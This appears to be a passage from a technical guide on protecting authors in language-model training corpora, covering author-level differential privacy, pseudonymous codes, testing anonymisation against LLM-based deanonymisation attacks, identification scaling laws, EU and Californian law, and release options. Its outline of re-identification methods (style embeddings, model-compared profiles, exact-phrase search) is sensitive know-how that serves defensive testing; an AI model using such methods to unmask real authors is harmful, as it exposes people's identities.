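DP-SGD normally clips and protects single training examples, not authors. If each example is one post, an author with 200 posts can push the model 200 times as far as the protection assumes, while the noise is still scaled to one post. By a standard result, a guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for one post gives a person with $k$ posts a guarantee of only

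$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)$$

With an epsilon of 2 per post, an author with two posts has an epsilon of 4, and an attacker's 50 percent suspicion could rise to 98 percent. With 200 posts, epsilon is 400 and the formula no longer gives a useful limit. To give that author an epsilon of 2, the builder would need 0.01 per post, which takes far more noise. These are worst-case limits, and an actual attacker may do much worse. Kandpal and colleagues found that protecting single examples only partially defended against user inference.

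*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to differential privacy, explains that a builder can either limit each person's number of examples and calculate the combined guarantee, or use a training method that clips each person's total contribution. Ordinary DP-SGD already protects people if everyone has exactly one example.

HU-Llama's format fits the last case unusually well, because each author formed a single training instance. Applying DP-SGD to those instances would protect whole histories if the accounting covers all three passes. The guarantee would apply to each code, not each person, so epsilon would double for someone who had two accounts or whose code changed once. A builder who uses changing codes should therefore rejoin each author's pieces for this calculation. The guarantee also wouldn't cover u4817's words quoted in another author's posts, which is one more reason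 to remove quotations.

### The largest private training runs and their cost

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start, on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Google's Gemma 2. It was then the largest openly available model trained this way. The table compares it with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

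| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Trivia scores suffered most, which makes sense because many trivia answers each appear in only a few training documents. Gemma 3 has a newer design than the private model, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training sets performance back by about five years. But when they tested the private model on about a million training passages, they found none that it had memorised, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some.

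VaultGemma's differential-privacy guarantee has an epsilon of 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion, but it applies to each 1,024-token sequence rather than to each author. The average Reddit author in LHLC would fill about seven sequences, which raises the epsilon for that author to about 14. If the author's 52 posts were in 52 different sequences, epsilon would rise to 104 and the guarantee would be useless. No public training run of similar size appears to offer a guarantee for whole authors.

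Author-level protection would be harder for LHLC because it has few authors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) explains that DP-SGD needs very large batches to average out the noise. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, over four times the number of authors in LHLC's training subset. With a batch of 10,000 authors and the same noise multiplier, the noise in each averaged update would be about 52 times as large as VaultGemma's.

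Fine-tuning an existing model is more realistic, since it takes far fewer steps. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on clinical notes with differential privacy. Strengthening the protection from an epsilon of 6.37 to 0.22 raised perplexity by about a quarter, from 26.6 to 33.1. Perplexity on notes from the training data and on other notes differed by no more than 0.1, which gives an attacker little sign of which notes were used in training. This protection also applied to single examples, so the results don't show how much protecting whole authors would raise perplexity.

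Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that the base model may already have memorised personal information, and that calling the fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security. The warning applies to any model built like HU-Llama, because Llama 3.1 already had its own training data before LHLC's builders removed account names.

### Whether codes hide who writes how

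If the corpus builder has replaced the username kettle_of_tarnwick everywhere, including inside other people's posts, a model trained only on this corpus shouldn't be able to name the account, however well it learns the author's style. This is an inference, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

It also covers only this copy of the posts. Other developers may have trained on the originals with the account names attached, and nothing a builder does to a later corpus will change that.

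A mixed case is more likely. A base model may have learned a little about kettle_of_tarnwick from named posts, then be trained further on the same account's full history under the code u4817. It might connect the two and become better at naming the account, even though the new corpus contains no names. One could test this by training two copies of the same base model, one with certain authors' coded histories and one without, and asking both to name those authors from new posts. If the copy trained with the histories did better, the codes would have failed to stop the model from linking those histories to what it already knew.

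Builders need codes to group each author's posts into a history, but they can at least leave the codes out of the training text. Otherwise the model might learn to write like author u4817 on request, and anyone who later worked out who u4817 was could use the model to imitate that person.

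## Testing a corpus and deciding how to release it

In December 2025, Anthropic redacted some identifying details from transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, then released the transcripts for anyone to download. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues later ran a language model with web access on 33 of the transcripts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). The model proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 of them correct.

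Nobody can withdraw a corpus once it is published, so the builder should try to break its anonymisation before releasing it. Soni and colleagues describe manual checks of LHLC but no test of this kind.

### Choosing the attacker

The builder starts by writing down who might attack the corpus, what auxiliary data each attacker has and what would count as success. For a corpus of Reddit posts, the list needs at least two attackers: a reader with a search engine who is curious about one author, and someone with a full Reddit archive who wants to match every author. A third is someone who knows one of the authors, such as an employer or a former partner. This third attack is hard to simulate because the person has information that no archive contains.

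A test for an open release should assume a skilled attacker. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the board of EU privacy regulators, cite a court case about a press release. The court assessed whether investigative journalists could identify the person described, because the press release was meant for journalists. An open corpus will reach people who are at least as skilled.

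The builder should also decide before testing which results would rule out an open release. Otherwise the builder may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

The first test is a search for exact wording. The builder draws 300 authors at random and searches for the three most distinctive sentences by each. The builder samples authors rather than posts because a random sample of posts would come mostly from the most active people. If the corpus contains public posts in their original wording, the search will probably find most of the accounts. The later tests measure whether an attacker could also find the authors' other accounts. If volunteers donated private messages, the search has to run on the builder's own machines, since typing the messages into a search engine would disclose them.

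### Building cases with known answers

The other tests need pairs of histories that the builder knows belong to the same person. The time split that Lermen and colleagues used on Reddit accounts provides them:

1. Draw authors at random from the raw data, split each history at a date, and discard the posts from the year around it.
2. Put the earlier half through every cleaning step. Leave the later half as an attacker would find it online.
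3. Add later halves from thousands of other people to the candidate pool.
4. Add cleaned earlier halves from people who have no later half in the pool. A good attack should propose no match for them.

Lermen and colleagues built two such datasets, one to develop the attack and one to produce the final results. If a builder sets the confidence threshold on the same authors used for the final results, the attack will look more precise than it is.

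They also dropped 83 people because the model refused to summarise their posts. A builder should report such people as untested, since another model might not refuse.

### Running the attacks

The builder should run at least two attacks on these pairs, one using a style embedding and one using a language model to compare profiles of facts. A third could combine the two methods, as Lermen and colleagues suggest for future work.

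Testers should also run each attack on the uncleaned earlier halves. If an attack identifies 40 percent of authors before cleaning and 5 percent afterwards, the cleaning has worked against that attack. If it identifies only 2 percent before cleaning, it is too weak for a low score afterwards to be much evidence that the cleaning worked.

Because the test may identify real people, an ethics board should approve it first. ETH Zurich's board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues, who avoided testing their method on genuinely pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts. A builder can do the same by testing on account histories that have been split in two and on volunteers who supply two accounts. The builder should delete the list of proposed matches afterwards. Using a hosted model also sends the posts to another company, so the builder needs either a suitable contract or a model that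 runs locally.

### What a test of 300 authors can establish

Suppose an attack finds none of 300 tested authors. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

This is the rule of three, which the section on personal details applied to posts. Lowering the limit for LHLC's training subset from almost 1,200 people to ten would require testing about 35,000 authors and finding no matches.

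The limit is weaker for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 authors are prolific and none of them is identified, the identification rate for prolific authors, who are the easiest to identify, could still be almost 10 percent. The builder should therefore group authors by how much they wrote and test several hundred in each group.

If the attack does find people, the result needs a confidence interval. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ authors, the 95 percent Wilson interval, which also works for small shares, is

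$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If the attack correctly matches 45 of 300 authors, recall is 15 percent and the interval runs from 11.4 to 19.5 percent.

Precision needs a separate check. If the attacker makes 30 guesses and all are right, the true error rate could still be about 10 percent by the rule of three. Showing that precision is at least 99 percent takes about 300 guesses with no errors, so a test with 300 authors can rarely support a figure for recall at 99 percent precision. Recall at 90 percent precision is more realistic.

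Even a correctly calculated interval can be too narrow. Lermen and colleagues give an interval of 42.1 to 48.2 percent for their LinkedIn result at 99 percent precision, but elsewhere they report 33.0 percent for the same pool. The Wilson interval treats the confidence threshold as fixed. A better method is to resample the tested authors many times with replacement and set the threshold again each time, so that the spread of the results includes the uncertainty in the threshold.

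All of these figures depend on the share of authors who have a match in the pool. The builder should report results for several plausible shares, using the precision formula from the earlier discussion of language-model matching.

### From a test pool to a whole platform

An attack that works on 1,000 candidates may fail on a million. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, developed a way to forecast the decline. They start with an attacker who has an exact description of each person, such as age, occupation and star sign. If four people share a description, the attacker has to pick one at random and is right a quarter of the time. Each group of identical descriptions, whatever its size, therefore yields one correct match on average. The expected share of people correctly identified among $n$ candidates is

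$$\kappa(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1 - (1-\pi_i)^n\right]$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of the population with description $i$. The sum is the expected number of different descriptions among $n$ people. If 100 bloggers have 60 different descriptions, the attacker identifies 60 percent of them on average.

Nobody knows all the shares $\pi_i$, so Rocher and colleagues summarise them with two numbers, entropy, which is the average information a description carries, and tail complexity, which measures how much of the population has rare descriptions. A builder can estimate both from the attack's accuracy at two or more pool sizes, without access to the descriptions.

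In their example, an attack identifies 99 percent of people among 100 candidates and 80 percent among 1,000. A straight line through those points, with pool size on a logarithmic scale, would give 61 percent among 10,000, but the scaling law gives about 21 percent. Accuracy can therefore fall slowly at first and then sharply. The number of people identified still rises, from 800 among 1,000 candidates to about 2,100 among 10,000.

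Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 accuracy curves. The table shows the typical forecasting error in percentage points.

| Forecast pool compared with tested pool | Exact descriptions | Lists, such as purchases or apps | Machine-learning matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 times larger | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 times larger | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

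Matching by writing style belongs in the last column. A builder who measures accuracy at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidate authors can make a rough forecast for 100,000, but a forecast for ten million would be little better than a guess.

The law is mathematically justified only for exact descriptions. Its use for machine-learning attacks is justified by how well it fits the data. It also predicts average accuracy when everyone has a match, not recall at fixed precision.

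A builder has to use a current attribution system to measure how accuracy falls as the number of candidate authors grows, because newer attacks have worked on pools of tens of thousands. Rocher and colleagues made a more reassuring forecast, but they based it on results from an older system tested on 500 people. They forecast that accuracy falls quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates, and they suggest that finding a comment's author among all of a country's internet users might work only for people with unusual styles or topics.

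Rocher and colleagues also warn against treating a low average identification rate as proof of anonymity. An attack that identifies 5 percent of people may reliably identify the same few unusual people.

### When European law treats a corpus as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others, and treat them differently, by means reasonably likely to be used. Those means can include information that only a third party has. An attack that is possible in theory but very unlikely in practice doesn't make a person identifiable.

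Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a dataset is anonymous if it meets three criteria: no record isolation, no linkage (discussed in the first section) and no inference. A record is everything in the dataset known to relate to the same individual, so an author's history is a single record. Two authors rarely have the same post history, so a corpus that keeps author links will almost always fail the record-isolation criterion and need further analysis. According to the guidelines, detailed records with many attributes are generally the easiest to re-identify. Inside Privacy reports that the EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

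Replacing names with codes doesn't by itself exempt data from data protection law. In January 2025, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) explains that data is still personal if someone could use additional information to attribute it to a person. The EDPB has been reworking the draft since a court ruling in September 2025. It was still a consultation version in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

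The ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned data resembling a small user-attributed corpus. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU's Court of Justice held that opinions relate to the people who express them, but that coded comments aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify who wrote them.

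This ruling is of limited help to the builder of a public corpus. Deloitte received unpublished comments, and only the agency could link the codes to names. Someone who receives u4817's posts could find the account without a key by searching for the sentence about the valve. The ruling is more useful for a corpus of donated private messages, if the recipient has no key and no other practical way to identify the authors.

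Even then, the builder has duties. The court decided that the agency should have told commenters which recipients would get their comments, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them. A builder who collects messages from volunteers should therefore name the planned recipients at the start. A company that processes the corpus on the builder's behalf, such as the provider of a hosted toxicity classifier, also can't treat it as anonymous if the builder can identify the authors.

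A builder needs a legal basis to collect public posts. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, discuss "legitimate interest" as a basis for private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI. To rely on it, an organisation must have such an interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the authors' rights don't outweigh it. The draft also covers organisations that reuse a dataset someone else scraped. It recommends leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping, and informing people individually unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

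Posts about health, religion or sexuality need a further exemption. The draft makes some allowance for organisations that collect small amounts of such data incidentally and take measures to avoid collecting it. Posts that a builder deliberately collects from a support forum for an illness would hardly count as incidental.

### Proposed changes, and California's different test

The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to reduce companies' compliance costs. The proposal would have written into the law that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

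EU governments rejected the new definition in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the current one and add standards for pseudonymisation. They also want to make AI training easier, which Rudl criticises in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) as opening up personal data at the expense of privacy. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so a builder should plan for the existing definition.

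California's Consumer Privacy Act, which Rijo (2026) compares with other laws in *Explaining de-identification*, treats data as deidentified only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business holding the data must also take reasonable measures to prevent re-identification, publicly commit not to attempt it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. An open download with no terms of use would fail the contract requirement, whatever the builder had removed from the corpus.

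But the Californian law is narrower in other ways. It applies mainly to larger commercial businesses, so it doesn't cover most universities. It also excludes much of what people have made public themselves, including posts they didn't restrict to a particular audience. A public blog post can therefore be personal data in Europe without being personal information under the Californian law.

### Four forms of access

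The form of release determines who can attempt re-identification and who can check research based on the corpus:

| Access | Who can attack the data | Who can check the research |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone, for as long as copies exist | Anyone |
| Post numbers only | Anyone who can retrieve the posts | Anyone who can afford to retrieve them, using only those that remain |
| Gated access under contract | Approved users, and anyone who gets a leaked copy | Approved users |
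| Analysis on a secured server | Approved users, under supervision, and the server's staff | Approved users, on the server |

Publishing only post numbers gives authors some control, because people who download the list later cannot retrieve posts that have been deleted from the platform. But each number leads straight to an account, so this method protects little besides deleted posts. It can also make research very expensive to check. *Advanced analytic social media tools and data* (Laitinen, 2025) describes four corpora from X with more than 700 million messages by 829,608 users. Collecting comparable data under X's rules would cost over 3 million euros and take about 58 years. If cost and time depended only on the number of messages, LHLC's 2.4 million tweets would take about 10,000 euros and ten weeks to collect.

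A contract can forbid re-identification, limit copying and require recipients to delete posts on request. Breaking it is still technically easy, and a builder who finds a leaked copy may not be able to tell which recipient it came from. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would help to trace a leak.

On a secured server, researchers bring their programs to the data and take away only approved results. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* lists such servers among the European Data Protection Board's recommended safeguards for research. They work well when the results are word counts or test scores, but the main result of work on a training corpus is a model with billions of parameters. If the model leaves the server, memorised posts may leave with it. The operator would have to test each model for memorisation, require author-level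 differential privacy, or keep the model on the server and let others query it. Training a large model also takes more computing power than most secured servers have.

Gated access is a reasonable default for public posts in their original wording. Donated messages and histories from health forums belong on a secured server. The builder can also divide a corpus by source and release each part under different terms. For example, LHLC's Gutenberg books, whose authors put their names on them, need none of the protection that its Reddit histories need.

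### Platform terms and the Bluesky collections

Public access to a post doesn't imply permission to train on it. Since 2023, Reddit's data API terms have required anyone training a model on users' posts to get permission from the rights holders. In June 2025, X banned the use of its content to train foundation models. Someone who downloads posts from an archive may never have accepted these terms, and a lawyer would need to judge whether they still apply. Terms change, so the builder should save a dated copy of them.

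StackExchange users license their posts for reuse on condition that others credit them, but anonymisation removes their names. A builder who strictly follows either the attribution or the anonymisation requirement may break the other, and should get legal advice before publishing StackExchange posts in a corpus.

Users may object to a dataset even when anyone can technically access the original posts. In November 2024, an employee of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, published a million posts from the social network Bluesky for machine-learning research, each with its author's permanent account identifier. Many users objected after the news site 404 Media reported on the dataset. The employee removed it and apologised, saying that he had violated principles of transparency and consent. Other people then published larger collections.

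Bluesky responded that it wouldn't train generative AI on users' posts but couldn't make outsiders respect users' wishes. In 2025, it proposed a setting that would let users signal whether they agree to various kinds of reuse. The signal isn't binding, but it gives corpus builders an easy way to leave out people who object.

Asking everyone for consent is much harder. Many people who wrote old posts have abandoned their accounts, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Consent is practical for a new project with volunteers. According to Digital Watch, the EDPB's research guidelines allow broad consent combined with later requests about particular projects.

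### Deletion after release

Removing posts from a published corpus can draw attention to them. A public list of removed posts would show which ones their authors wanted to hide. So would a new version with only one author's history missing, because anyone with both versions could compare them. It is safer to collect removal requests, publish a new version every few months and require approved users to delete the old one. Urgent cases, such as a post that exposes someone's address, can't wait for the next version.

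None of this removes a post from a model that has already trained on it. The builder can promise to leave the post out of future training, but should tell people that the promise doesn't cover models already trained. European law allows some limits on erasure for scientific research, so the builder should say in advance which requests it may refuse.

### Whether public posts are fair to reuse

Defenders of reuse point out that anyone can already read a public post, and that its author chose to publish it. Linguists and psychologists need these posts for their research. If every author had to agree, only companies that can afford licences from the platforms could study how people write. Someone determined to find u4817 could also read the account's own page, so the corpus adds little to what they can learn.

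The opposing argument is that collecting posts into histories changes what they reveal. Someone who mentions a night shift in February and a half marathon in September may never have intended to publish a profile that combines the two. The collection also keeps posts after people delete them or close their accounts. Lermen and colleagues take this side for their own data, concluding that they should not release the profiles they used to other researchers, even though the profiles were public.

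The first argument is strongest for an active account whose page still displays everything in the corpus. It is much weaker for deleted posts and accounts joined across platforms (see the section on account names), and for old posts that are hard to find on the original site. Scale also weakens it, because an attacker with a corpus can search 100,000 histories at once. A builder who relies on the posts being public should check shortly before release that they still are.

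### What to document

Anyone who receives the corpus should also receive a record of:

- the sources, collection dates, licences and platform terms, with dated copies;
- each cleaning step, with software versions, thresholds, and the posts and authors lost;
- what one author code covers, who keeps the key or table, and when they will destroy it;
- the attackers simulated, their auxiliary data, and the models used;
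- how many authors the builder tested and dropped, and recall at fixed precision before and after cleaning, with confidence intervals;
- the legal basis for collection and, if the builder calls the data anonymous, for whom;
- the access rules, including whether trained models may leave a secured server;
- a contact for deletion requests, with a deadline for replies;
- the date of the next re-identification test, since a corpus that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's.
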